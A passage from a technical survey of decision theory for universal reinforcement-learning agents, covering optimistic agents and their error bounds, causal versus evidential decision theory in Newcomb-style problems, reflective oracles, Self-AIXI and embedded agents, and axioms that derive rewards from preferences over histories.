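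An optimist stops taking C as soon as C can no longer be the best action. It may still know θ₂ too roughly to decide between A and B, and it then has to learn more by taking B. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that in problems of this kind the usual optimistic methods can do worse than the best strategy by an arbitrarily large factor, and argue that Thompson sampling has the same flaw. *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) uses the case as a test and reports that its algorithms perform much better on it than standard optimism and Thompson sampling.

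So it can be rational to take an action that is certain to be inferior. An agent that satisfied the strict axioms and planned over all n steps would take C, because the value of a policy includes the value of what the agent learns from it. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Inq, also explores purely to learn. It is strongly asymptotically optimal, which no deterministic optimist can be.

### The optimistic agent

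For sequential problems, the set of beliefs becomes a finite set Ξ of environments, each of which may be a mixture. After history h, the agent finds

π° = argmax max V(π, ξ | h)

where the first maximum is over all policies π and the second over all ξ in Ξ. It takes the first action of the winning policy, observes the percept, conditions every ξ on the new history, and calculates again.

This rule weakens the effect of a bad prior. In the earlier example of two buttons, an agent whose Ξ contains both the dogmatic prior and the ordinary beliefs presses the right button, because the ordinary beliefs give it a value of 0.927 and neither prior gives the left button a value above 0.3. A threat in one prior cannot prevent exploration if another prior gives exploration a high enough value. Sunehag and Hutter suggest including the universal mixtures of several reference machines that seem natural,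 which makes the agent less dependent on any one machine, but they do not claim to have solved the problem of choosing a machine.

Their line-world example shows how optimism differs from averaging. An agent starts on the first of six squares in a row and can step left or right. The first square gives a reward of 0 and the next four give −1. The sixth gives 1 at every step in environment ν₁ and −1 in environment ν₂. (The printed text swaps the two names when it explains where walking right is optimal.) With γ = 0.9, walking to the end and staying there is worth −3.44 + 6.56 = 3.12 in ν₁. For an agent that gives the two environments equal weight, the journey is worth only about −1.5, because the agent may find −1 at the end and have to walk back. It therefore stays on the first square and never learns which environment it is in. The optimist with Ξ = {ν₁, ν₂} values the journey at 3.12 and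 staying at 0, so it walks right.

An agent with a single prior would also set off if the prior gave enough weight to high rewards. For example, with a third environment in which the last square gives 5, and equal weights on all three, the journey is worth about 8.8. If ν₁ is the true environment, the agent discovers that the reward is only 1 and stays, which is optimal. If ν₂ is true, it walks back, having lost about 6.1 in total. The guarantees that follow do not count such losses, because they compare the agent only with the best policy from its current history onward.

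### Convergence with several priors

Sunehag and Hutter first prove a result for AIXI with a single prior ξ. Suppose ξ dominates the true environment μ, and from some time on, the best value in ξ is at least the best value in μ. Then for every ε > 0, AIXI's value in μ eventually stays within ε of the best achievable value.

The proof uses a 1962 theorem by the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. If every event to which Q gives probability zero also has probability zero under the true distribution P, then P and Q merge as observations accumulate. This means that with P-probability 1, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, including events about the whole infinite future, tends to zero. Dominance ensures that the condition holds. The values of AIXI's policy in μ and ξ differ by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest difference in probability, so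 this gap also tends to zero. For late enough histories,

V(π, μ | h) ≥ V(π, ξ | h) − ε = V*(ξ | h) − ε ≥ V*(μ | h) − ε

The first step follows from merging, the equality holds because π is the best policy for ξ, and the last step is the assumption of optimism. For an AIXI agent that has stopped exploring too early, only the last step fails, because the agent underestimates what other policies could achieve.

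With a finite set Ξ, every prior must still dominate μ, but only one at a time has to be optimistic about it, and which one can change. The proof is harder because the agent may rely on a different prior at each step. Sunehag and Hutter construct an artificial environment that, after each history, behaves like the prior the agent is then using. They use the Bellman equation to show that the value of the agent's policy in this environment is at least the highest value achievable in any member of Ξ. All the priors merge with μ along the agent's actual path, so the artificial environment does too, and the agent's true value ends up close to that highest value.

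The optimism assumption is hard to satisfy for a large class of environments. Because the agent is deterministic, it cannot be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. So for any finite set of dominant priors, there are computable environments about which no prior in the set stays optimistic.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) takes the 2015 paper to show that maximising expected utility alone can be strictly worse than optimism. This is true if policies are judged by eventual performance, but it cannot be true if they are judged by expected value under the agent's own prior, since no policy has a higher expected value than the one that maximises it. In the line world, the agent with equal weights expects to lose 1.5 by exploring, so it is right to stay at home if it trusts those weights.

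### Finite lists of deterministic environments

The strongest guarantees are for an agent that knows the true environment is on a finite list of deterministic ones. The agent picks the pair of policy and environment with the highest value and follows that policy until a percept contradicts that environment. It then deletes every contradicted environment and picks again. Sunehag and Hutter prove that after some finite time, this agent's value equals the best achievable.

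The agent can delete only finitely many environments, so the deletions eventually stop. After that, its chosen environment ν* predicts every percept correctly, and the agent receives exactly the value it expects. That value is at least as high as the best value in any remaining environment, including the true one. ν* may still differ from the true environment, but only in what would happen if the agent acted differently.

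This argument requires that an uncontradicted choice stays the best choice. Suppose instead that after some steps, a policy π̃ in an environment ν̃ had a higher value than continuing as planned. Because ν̃ is consistent with the history, it predicts the same rewards for the steps already taken. Taking those steps and then following π̃ in ν̃ would therefore have had a higher total value at the start than the agent's actual choice, which is impossible because the agent chose the option with the highest value. With geometric discounting, the deterministic optimist is time consistent until its choice is contradicted. The reversal after the coin toss could happen only because the outcome was random under both beliefs.

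The theorem does not limit how long all this takes, but a second one limits the number of serious mistakes. For a list of N environments and rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's value is more than ε below the best achievable at no more than

(N − 1) · ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ)

steps. For 10 environments, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is 9 × 4.605/0.1, or at most 414 steps. (The tolerance of 0.1 is 1 per cent of the largest possible value, which is 10.) The bound in Sunehag and Hutter's 2012 paper had N in place of N − 1, which allows 460 steps. The improvement comes from the fact that no percept contradicts the true environment.

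Rewards more than 44 steps away are worth less than 0.1 in total. If the chosen environment predicts the next 44 steps correctly, the agent therefore gets within 0.1 of the value it expects, which is at least the true optimum. A mistake larger than 0.1 can happen only in the 44 steps before a contradiction. There are at most nine contradictions, so such mistakes can happen in at most 396 steps. The formula gives a slightly higher bound because it replaces ln(1/γ) with 1 − γ.

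Random environments require a less strict test, because a percept may be improbable without being impossible. The agent drops an environment once the history's probability under that environment falls to a fraction z of its highest probability under any environment on the list. With 10 environments and z = 0.01, the chance of ever dropping the true one is at most 9 per cent. If the true environment stays on the list, the agent's value eventually comes within any ε of the best.

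Sunehag and Hutter also consider an agent that gradually adds candidates from an infinite list of deterministic environments. Their result is for an agent that maximises only its next reward. If it has added at most √t environments by step t, it makes at most about 1,000 mistakes in the first million steps, not counting those made before it adds the true environment. Its proportion of mistakes tends to zero, so it is weakly asymptotically optimal. Adding candidates more slowly reduces later mistakes, but the agent then takes longer to add the true environment.

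### Environments built from laws

A bound proportional to N is of little use if the list is long, and Sunehag and Hutter note that no agent can do better in general. But many environments share parts. Sunehag and Hutter define a law as a rule that uses the history and action to predict some features of the next percept, but not necessarily all of them. A set of laws is complete if, in every situation, each feature is predicted by at least one law, and coherent if no two laws ever disagree. Every complete and coherent set determines one environment.

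In their example, each percept consists of m binary features that never change. There are 2ᵐ such environments but only 2m laws, one for each value of each feature. The error bound replaces N − 1 with the number of laws minus the smallest number of laws that make up a complete environment. In this example, the difference is 2m − m = m.

The agent in this example sees all the features at once, so one percept would settle everything. The saving is clearer with 20 levers, each of which either always pays 1 or always pays 0, where the agent pulls one lever at a time. There are 1,048,576 possible environments, and with the same γ and ε as before, the original bound allows about 48 million bad steps. There are only 40 laws, two for each lever, and every complete environment uses 20 of them, so the new bound allows (40 − 20) × 46.05, or 921. A pull that pays 0 refutes the law that the lever always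 pays 1, and with it every environment that contains that law. The agent acts as it did before, because refuting a law removes only environments that the percept already contradicts. The new bound is smaller because it counts refuted laws instead of refuted environments.

Coherence is important for this argument. If laws could overrule one another, a wrong prediction might refute a combination of laws without refuting any single law, and the agent could not exclude so many environments at once.

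### Meeting the bound by ruining one's prospects

Like asymptotic optimality, these bounds do not account for opportunities the agent has already lost. As Sunehag and Hutter point out, an agent can therefore meet them by destroying itself. Making few errors guarantees a large reward only if the environment is safe, meaning that the best achievable value is the same after every history.

They respond by requiring rational action as well as a good bound, and they acknowledge that this cannot prevent disaster. The requirement does exclude an agent that destroys itself even though all its hypotheses predict this outcome and a better action is available.

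An optimistic agent can still make reckless bets. Suppose an agent with ten candidate environments can earn 0.9 at every step by staying where it is. If it leaps, it will earn 1 at every step in one of the environments and 0 in the other nine. The optimist leaps because its best case is better than staying. An agent that weighted the environments equally would stay, because it would expect an average of only 0.1 per step from leaping. The weaker axioms permit the optimist's choice, and the optimist still satisfies its error bound after landing in one of the nine bad environments. A finite list limits the number of such experiments, because the agent can pursue no more than nine false hypotheses. The agents in Cohen and colleagues' theorem on destruction and incapacitation have no such limit.

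Sunehag and Hutter also describe a more careful agent. It first pessimistically rules out every action that would lead to disaster in at least one environment on its list. It then chooses optimistically among the remaining actions, and the bounds apply to what those actions can still achieve. This agent does not leap, but it may rule out the best action. In the heaven and hell example, it rules out both buttons and has to reconsider them. The same would happen with a list of all computable environments, because every action leads to hell in some computable environment.

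## When an action is also evidence: sequential causal and evidential theories, 2012 to 2026

Cautious and optimistic agents both treat an environment as a rule that gives the probability of each percept after a history and an action. This rule has a clear meaning only if nothing in the environment influences what the agent does. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, study agents whose environment does influence their actions. Their example is looking at cat pictures online, which is a way to procrastinate and may also be a sign of bad air in the room. If bad air causes headaches, the probability of a headache "given" the action is ambiguous. It could mean the probability for a person who happens to be looking at cat pictures, or for a person whom someone else made look at them.

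Let s be a hidden state that influences both the action a and the percept e. The agent's model then has three parts: P(s), P(a | s) and P(e | s, a). The two readings are

P(e | a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · P(e | s, a)

P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(s) · P(e | s, a)

The notation do(a), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that something outside the model sets the action, which removes the influence of s on a. Evidential decision theory, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed, maximises expected reward under the first formula. Causal decision theory uses the second. If the action does not depend on s, then P(s | a) = P(s) and the theories agree. The probabilities that Sunehag and Hutter derive for each action fit either reading.

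### Newcomb's problem and the parasite

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent can take a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open one that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and the agent initially considers the box equally likely to be full or empty:

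| Choice | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| closed box only | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| both boxes | $11,000 | $501,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in place, so taking both gives $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains, and that an action should not change an agent's beliefs about things it cannot affect. The argument for taking one box is that the choice is excellent evidence about the contents, and that people who take one box usually leave with $1 million. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, 31.4 per cent favoured two boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured one. An evidential agent takes one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time, so Everitt and colleagues think that problems with this structure are common, for example when employers predict whether their employees are trustworthy.

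Their second problem makes the evidential theory look worse. A parasite makes its hosts ill, at a cost of 10, and also attracts them to cats. Half of all agents have it. Infected agents pet a kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy agents with probability 0.2. Petting is pleasant, with a reward of 1, and does not cause infection. After petting, the probability of infection is 0.8, so the evidential value of petting is 1 − 8 = −7, and that of leaving the kitten alone is −2. The causal values are −4 and −5. The evidential agent gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about its health. (Philosophers usually discuss this as the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer.)

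Defenders of the evidential theory reply with the tickle defence. The parasite presumably works by making the agent feel attracted to the kitten. An agent that notices this feeling already has the evidence, so deciding to pet the kitten adds no further evidence. This reply requires that the agent can observe everything through which the parasite affects its choice, which the model above does not allow.

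Everitt and colleagues propose to judge a theory by whether its followers win. They count taking one box and petting the kitten as the winning moves, and conclude that neither theory is satisfactory. But they are not making the same comparison in both problems. If we compare people who choose differently, those who take one box end up richer, and those who leave the kitten alone end up healthier. If we compare the options of one person in a fixed situation, two boxes and petting both win. To get one box and petting, we have to ask what would happen if the agent had a different decision procedure, since this would change the prediction but not the infection. Timeless and updateless decision theory pursue this idea, but Everitt and colleagues note that both had so far resisted an explicit formal statement. (Agents whose beliefs are sets of probabilities can reach the one-box answer by another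 route.)

### Three values for a policy

In a sequential problem, the agent's model μ includes the hidden state and the agent's own actions:

μ(s, a₁e₁…aₜeₜ) = μ(s) · Πᵢ μ(aᵢ | s, hᵢ) · μ(eᵢ | s, hᵢaᵢ)

where hᵢ is the history before step i. The model must give every action a positive probability, because the agent could not otherwise condition on taking it. The agent may in fact follow a deterministic policy, but while it deliberates it does not yet know which.

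Everitt and colleagues define three value functions for a policy π over a fixed lifetime. All three have the form of the Bellman equation and differ only in the probability of the next percept:

- **Action-evidential:** V(π | ha) = Σₑ μ(e | ha) · [ r + V(π | hae) ]
- **Policy-evidential:** V(π | ha) = Σₑ μ(e | ha, π) · [ r + V(π | hae) ]
- **Causal:** V(π | ha) = Σₑ μ(e | h, do(a)) · [ r + V(π | hae) ]

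Conditioning on π means conditioning on the event that all the agent's remaining actions agree with π. The evidential theory has two versions because an agent can treat either its next action alone or its whole plan as evidence about the hidden state. The two versions agree when only one decision remains.

The policy-evidential agent does not fit the basic model of an environment, because it can give the next percept different probabilities after the same history and action, depending on what it plans to do later. The 2011 axioms permit this, as with the farmer whose probability of rain depended on his plans for a drought.

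Everitt and colleagues prove that, for the causal theory, the corresponding choice makes no difference to the next percept. Intervening on a later action cuts the link between the hidden state and that action, so the action provides no evidence about the hidden state. It also cannot influence an earlier percept, because causes precede their effects.

That proof covers only the next percept, and the causal value of a longer plan is still ambiguous. In the definition, the probability of the hidden state at each step depends on the whole history, including the agent's earlier actions. Suppose an agent first decides whether to pet the kitten and then whether to pay 4 for a cure. If it pets the kitten, it will later believe that it is infected with probability 0.8 and will buy the cure, for a total of 1 − 4 = −3. If it does not, it will put the probability at 0.2 and skip the cure, for an expected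 total of −2. The causal agent, as defined, therefore does not pet the kitten, as an evidential agent would not.

If both actions count as interventions from the beginning, the probability of infection stays at 0.5. Petting and buying the cure is then worth −3, and doing neither is worth −5. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the causal theory using an agent that updates its beliefs on percepts but never on its own actions. This agent therefore pets the kitten and buys the cure, but it can never learn anything about itself from its past behaviour.

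### The kitten and the doctor

Everitt and colleagues use a longer version of the parasite problem to distinguish the two evidential theories. The agent is infected with probability 0.5 and can either pay a doctor 4 to remove any parasite or stay at home. A healthy agent that stays at home always meets a kitten. An infected agent that stays at home meets one with probability 0.2 and falls ill afterwards. If it meets no kitten, it falls ill at once. The penalty for illness, the reward for petting and the probabilities of petting are as before.

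Both evidential agents would leave a kitten alone. An agent that has met a kitten and not petted it is infected with probability 0.02/0.42 = 1/21, so its expected loss is 10/21. The theories differ about the decision to stay at home:

- The action-evidential agent gives immediate illness a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Staying at home is worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) ≈ −4.3, so the agent pays the doctor.
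- The policy-evidential agent also conditions on its plan not to pet. This lowers the probability of immediate illness to 10/31, or about 0.32. Staying at home is now worth −110/31 ≈ −3.5, so the agent does not pay.

The causal agent would pet a kitten if it met one. It values staying at home at −4.4 and sees the doctor.

Under policy-evidential choice, the probability of illness drops because of a detail of the model. An agent that has fallen ill still chooses between two actions that have no effect. The model gives each action a probability of 0.5, so only half of the histories with immediate illness agree with any particular plan. Everitt and colleagues instead attribute the choice to the agent taking its disposition not to pet as a sign of health. But their formula conditions only on actions in situations that arise, and an agent that falls ill at once never meets a kitten, so it cannot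 violate the plan by petting one.

If we remove this idle choice, the plan not to pet raises the probability of immediate illness to 0.4/0.82, or about 0.49. Staying at home is then worth about −5.1, and the agent sees the doctor. If instead the model gives one of the idle actions a probability of 0.1, the agent can plan to take that action whenever it falls ill. Because the action is improbable, this plan lowers the probability the agent assigns to immediate illness to 0.04/0.46, or about 0.09, and staying at home appears to be worth −1.3.

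Everitt and colleagues consider a similar trick, in which an agent plans improbable responses to rain in order to make rain less likely. They answer that most such plans are not time consistent, because once it rains the agent will prefer some other action. This answer does not cover responses that leave the agent no worse off, such as the gesture.

### Paying to be bound, and refusing to look

Two variants of Newcomb's problem show what agents following each theory will pay for. In the first, the agent can spend $300,000, before the predictor acts, to sign an agreement that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. After signing, it does best to take one box, and the predictor foresees this, so signing is worth $700,000 under all three theories. The evidential agents refuse to sign because they would take one box anyway, and they value refusing at $990,000. The causal agent values refusing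 at $501,000, so it signs. It would not sign if the prediction had already been made.

In the second variant, the agent may look into the closed box before choosing. The causal agent is indifferent to looking because it will take both boxes either way. The evidential agents refuse to look, because once they know what the box contains, their choice is no longer evidence about it and they would take both boxes. The action-evidential agent values looking at $501,000 and not looking at $990,000, so it would pay up to $489,000 to keep the box closed. The policy-evidential agent values the plan of looking and then taking one box at $990,000, but rejects the plan because it would not follow through. A resolute agent in McClennen's sense could look and then take one box as planned.

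These are the decisions in all five problems:

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | one box | one box | two boxes |
| Newcomb with agreement | refuse, one box | refuse, one box | sign, one box |
| Newcomb with looking | don't look, one box | don't look, one box | indifferent, two boxes |
| Parasite | don't pet | don't pet | pet |
| Parasite with doctor | doctor, don't pet | no doctor, don't pet | doctor, pet |

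### What belongs in the hidden state

The causal agent's decisions depend on the hidden-state structure of its model, which no observation of actions and percepts can reveal. A second model of the simple parasite problem has only one hidden state. In it, half of all agents pet the kitten, and the probability of falling ill is 0.8 for those who pet and 0.2 for those who do not. This model gives every history the same probability as the original. But petting and illness no longer have a common cause, so the difference in risk must be an effect of petting. The causal value of petting therefore drops from −4 to −7, and the causal agent now does not pet the kitten.

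Everitt and colleagues show that the same merging of states is possible for any model. It never affects the evidential agents, because their values depend only on the probabilities of actions and percepts, but it always makes the causal agent agree with the action-evidential one. The modeler has to decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state and which is chance in the environment, and Everitt and colleagues say no general principle for this is known. An evidential theorist can count it as an advantage that the evidential agent does not need this input. A causal theorist can reply that the input is information about what causes what, and that an agent without it cannot tell a symptom from a cause.

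### Causal beliefs from preferences

If causal beliefs are an additional input, a representation theorem might derive them from preferences, as Savage's theorem does for probabilities. Halpern and Piermont prove such a theorem in *Subjective Causality* (2024). They describe the world by variables. Some have values fixed from outside, and each of the rest has an equation that determines its value from those of other variables. An intervention directly sets one or more of the variables that have equations, overriding those equations. The agent ranks interventions, including conditional ones such as "if it is cold, light the stove, and otherwise open the window".

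The central idea is a test for causal belief. Suppose a healthy agent compares two interventions: "pet the kitten" and "pet the kitten and also stay healthy". If it believes that petting will leave it healthy, the addition changes nothing, so it is indifferent between the two. If it would pay more for the second, it believes that petting would make it ill. Halpern and Piermont use five axioms:

- **Cancellation:** if two lists of plans prescribe the same interventions equally often in every situation, the agent cannot rank each plan in the first list at least as high as its counterpart in the second, and one of them strictly higher.
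- **Model uniqueness:** once the outside variables are fixed, at most one complete description of the world matters to the agent's preferences.
- **Definiteness:** after any intervention, every other variable has some value.
- **Centeredness:** setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else.
- **Recursivity:** no chain of influence returns to its starting point.

An agent satisfies these axioms if and only if it prefers interventions with higher expected utility under some set of equations, probabilities for the outside variables, and utilities for outcomes. If exactly one value passes the test for each variable, the equations are unique in every situation to which the agent gives positive probability. If an agent is indifferent to any change in a variable, its preferences cannot show what it believes about that variable.

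The theorem gives no reason to prefer the causal theory to the evidential one, because it starts from an agent that already ranks interventions. It also covers only one step, so the agent may test the situation before it acts but cannot plan a second intervention that depends on the results of the first. Halpern and Piermont expect such sequences to be harder, and note that rival theories of causation disagree about them. The order in which an agent sets two variables makes no difference in their equations, but it can matter in David Lewis's theory, where an intervention moves the agent to the most similar world in which the change is true. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a causal agent should learn from its own earlier actions. The answer to that question determined whether the agent above would pet the kitten before buying a cure.

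### Predicting oneself

So far, the agent has been given a model of its own actions, but a universal agent would have to learn one. In 2012 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring took the first formal step towards such an agent in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. They proposed a measure of intelligence for an agent whose program is run by the environment, which can also modify the program and limits its time and memory. Such an agent is embedded, and a complete theory of its world would also predict its actions.

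AIXI cannot fill this role, because its mixture contains only environments that a program can approximate from below, and AIXI itself is harder to compute than that. A world that contains AIXI, or another agent like it, is therefore outside AIXI's class of environments, and the convergence theorems do not apply. Enlarging the class does not obviously help, because an agent that plans with the larger class may itself lie outside it. Two agents that try to predict each other by simulation have a similar problem, since each simulates the other simulating it, without end.

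A reflective oracle avoids this problem, and AIQI also relies on one. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version. A program can query the oracle about whether some program, possibly itself, will produce a given output with probability greater than p. The oracle returns yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer at random.

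The random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program asks whether it will output A with probability greater than 0.3, then outputs B if the answer is yes and A if it is no. If the probability of A were above 0.3, the oracle would always answer yes and the program would never output A. If it were below 0.3, the oracle would always answer no and the program would always output A. So the probability must be exactly 0.3, and the oracle must answer yes 70 per cent of the time. By asking about different thresholds, a program can determine any such probability to any desired precision. If a program might run forever without output, the oracle distributes the missing probability among the possible outputs, so the semimeasures of Solomonoff's theory become ordinary probability distributions.

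An agent can plan with a mixture over all environments that programs with access to the oracle can generate. Such an agent can itself be a program with access to the oracle, so this class of environments includes worlds that contain such agents. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this property in 2016 to give agents in a shared world mutually consistent beliefs, and proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Wyeth and colleagues correct and extend their work, showing that some limit-computable agents, based on Thompson sampling, learn to play against one another in every computable game, even if they do not know the rules. For any ε > 0, the probability that an agent's policy is within ε of the best response to the others tends to 1.

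### Self-AIXI

These agents can predict themselves but still plan as AIXI does, by comparing everything they might do in the future. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) replaces most of this planning with prediction. Its agent, Self-AIXI, combines AIXI's mixture of environments, which it updates on percepts, with a mixture of policies, which it updates on its own actions as if it were watching someone else. At each step, Self-AIXI values each available action assuming that it will afterwards behave as the policy mixture predicts, and takes the action with the highest value.

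Self-AIXI's choice is, by its own estimate, at least as good as the behaviour it predicted. The policy mixture then learns to predict these improved choices, which raises the agent's estimates of what it can achieve, and the next choice improves on those estimates. In experiments, an approximate version of Self-AIXI did better than an approximate version of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

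Catt and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, the expected difference between Self-AIXI's value and the best value in the mixture of environments tends to zero. One assumption is that the mixture of policies includes Self-AIXI's own policy. They did not construct a rich class of policies with this property, but Wyeth and colleagues and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* later constructed one using reflective oracles.

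Another assumption, about actions the agent does not take, can fail in simple cases. Suppose the farmer's two-season problem repeats forever, and he has always eaten the grain and gone fishing. His self-model contains two policies consistent with this. One, with weight 0.9, would fish after sowing whatever the weather. The other, with weight 0.1, is his actual policy, which would harvest after rain. Sowing therefore seems worth only 0.9 × (0.7 × 0.46 + 0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 0.40 over the two seasons, and the chance of learning a better habit adds about 0.02. Eating the grain is worth 0.66, so he eats it. Both policies predicted this, so their weights do not change, and he never finds out that he would have harvested. A farmer who planned both seasons would sow and get 0.738.

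The proof excludes this case by requiring that the shortfall from the best value after any action be less than 1/γ times the shortfall after the agent's own actions. With γ = 0.9 the limit is about 1.11, but by the farmer's own estimates the ratio is about 2. Catt and colleagues conjecture that their condition holds except in exotic classes, but the farmer's case is an ordinary one. Kim and Lee consider the assumptions unjustified and add a small probability of random actions, as in their own agent. The farmer would then sow occasionally and learn what he does next. Kim and Lee prove that this version eventually comes close to the best value without those assumptions.

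### Copies of oneself

Self-AIXI's beliefs about its policy are separate from its beliefs about the environment, so its actions give it no evidence about the environment. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* have a single mixture ρ over whole universes. Each universe assigns probabilities to both the agent's actions and its percepts, and the agent uses both to update the universes' weights. The mixture therefore provides a self-model, ρ(a | h), and a prediction of percepts, ρ(e | ha), in which the action counts as evidence. The agent follows the policy with the highest action-evidential value.

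The difference is clearest when an agent meets a copy of itself. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, each player receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the other player receives 0. A causal agent that thinks its twin will cooperate with probability q expects 2q from cooperating and 1 + 2q from defecting, so it always defects. Let c be the probability that the twin makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice the agent makes. An evidential agent expects 2c from cooperating and 3 − 2c from defecting, so it cooperates if c is above 3/4. If the other player is either an exact copy or a stranger who tosses a coin, the probability of a match is 1/2 plus half the probability of a copy, so the agent cooperates if it thinks a copy is more likely than a stranger.

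An agent whose prior favours short programs can take copies of itself into account without being told that they are possible. If the agent's program takes 100 bits, a universe with two unrelated agents needs about 200 bits for their programs, whereas a universe with two copies needs 100 bits and a short instruction to repeat the program. This prior therefore gives the universe with copies far more weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that under a Solomonoff prior over universes, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. If a prior instead makes policies and environments independent, the embedded agent behaves exactly like an ordinary one.

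The main convergence theorem assumes that ρ dominates the true universe, which includes the agent. The agent's predictions of its own actions and percepts then become accurate. Such agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is (nearly) the best response to its own beliefs. As with AIXI, the predictions become accurate only for what actually happens. Two agents that always cooperate never see how the other would respond to defection, so their beliefs about this come from their priors. The theorem is equally compatible with two agents that always defect because each believes the other would not cooperate in return. Cooperation is therefore possible for embedded agents but not guaranteed, even between copies.

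Any embedded agent of this kind makes the same choices as an ordinary agent that is certain its environment is ρ(e | ha) and treats every probability in it as an effect of its actions. The two would differ only if they used their separate hypotheses to explore, as in Thompson sampling. The causal agent also maximises expected value in a single environment, with probabilities μ(e | h, do(a)). The embedded and causal agents can therefore both satisfy the 2011 axioms, although in Newcomb's problem the embedded agent takes one box, expecting a million dollars, and the causal agent takes both boxes to gain the extra thousand.

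## Deriving rewards from preferences over histories, 2019 to 2026

The 2011 axioms take rewards as given and derive beliefs. The reverse problem is to start with an agent's ranking of whole histories and determine when a sum of rewards can express it. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that this is always possible. His reward hypothesis states that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives.

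### One utility for each history

If the outcomes are complete histories, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms give each history a utility but do not relate the utilities of different histories. A step is an action together with its percept. With ten possible steps, there are a million six-step histories, and their utilities may all be unrelated.

As Bowling and colleagues point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, this makes the hypothesis true in a trivial sense. Let u be the utility, with u = 0 for the empty history, and let the reward for step t after history h be u(ht) − u(h). The rewards along any history then add up to its utility. But the agent has to remember the whole history to work out the next reward. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, or on the current state and action, and the interesting question is when such a reward is enough.

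### A discount that depends on state and action

Pitis considers prospects, each of which is a state together with a policy to follow from it. The agent ranks lotteries over prospects, and what happened earlier does not affect the ranking. The lotteries satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and three others:

- **Irrelevance of unrealisable actions:** two policies that lead to the same behaviour from a state are equally good there.
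- **Dynamic consistency:** the agent ranks the ways it could continue after an action identically just before and just after taking it.
- **Horizon continuity:** the utility of following a policy for n steps and then switching to another approaches that of never switching, as n grows.

Pitis proves that the utility of taking action a in state s and then following policy π has the form

U(s, a, π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, π)]

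where s′ is the next state. This is the Bellman equation, except that the discount Γ can differ between states and actions.

Pitis's example shows why a fixed discount is not enough. A walker follows a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path, and can drop down one path at a time but never climb. The walker values staying on the high path at 50, the middle path at 0 and the low path at 100. Dropping from the middle path to the low one is worth 80 if done at once, or 70 after one more step on the middle path. Dropping from the high path to the low one without delay is worth 70, or 60 after one more step on the high path.

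With a fixed discount γ, the reward for a step along the middle path must be 70 − 80γ, and for a step along the high path 60 − 70γ. The first is larger by 10(1 − γ). Staying in the middle forever is therefore worth 10 more than staying high, whatever γ is, although the walker values it at 50 less. Variable discounts remove the conflict:

| Step | Reward | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| high, stay | 25 | 0.5 |
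| high, drop | −2 | 0.9 |
| middle, stay | 0 | 0.875 |
| middle, drop | −10 | 0.9 |
| low, stay | 10 | 0.9 |

Staying high forever is now worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and staying high for one more step and then dropping is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60.

For any fixed discount γ below 1, Pitis constructs rewards under which the optimal policy stays optimal and keeps its utility. But these rewards can misrank suboptimal policies. At γ = 0.9, staying high is worth −30 under these rewards, while dropping to the middle path and remaining there is worth −20. By the walker's own preferences, the two are worth 50 and −2.

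Γ can even exceed 1. The economists Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein had ruled this out because repeating the same step forever would give some histories unlimited utility. Pitis replies that such repetition may be impossible, just as a chess player cannot keep making the same opening move in a game. Suppose a walker who tries to stay high slips to the middle path half the time and then drops to the low one. With a discount of 1.2 for staying high, the attempt still has a finite utility U, because U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80) gives U = 182.5.

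When the past does affect preferences, the state can include it. Pitis groups together all histories that end in the same state and lead to the same ranking of later policies, and treats each group as a new state. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, finds the smallest memory of the past that is enough for problems with a finite horizon. Two histories can share a memory if they end in the same physical state, each plan is as good after one as after the other, and both conditions still hold after any further step. The diner who dislikes eating the same dish twice in a row needs to remember only yesterday's dish.

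### Memoryless preferences

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, obtain a similar equation from a single extra axiom, memorylessness. If the agent prefers lottery A over histories to lottery B, it must also prefer tA to tB, where t is any step placed in front of every history in the lottery. The utility then has the form

u(th) = r(t) + m(t) · u(h)

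with a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) on everything that follows. The proof is short:

1. Define a second utility v(h) = u(th), which judges each history by what it is worth after step t.
2. By memorylessness, v and u rank all lotteries in the same way.
3. Two utilities that rank all lotteries in the same way differ only in their zero and unit, so v(h) = r + m · u(h) for some number r and some positive m.
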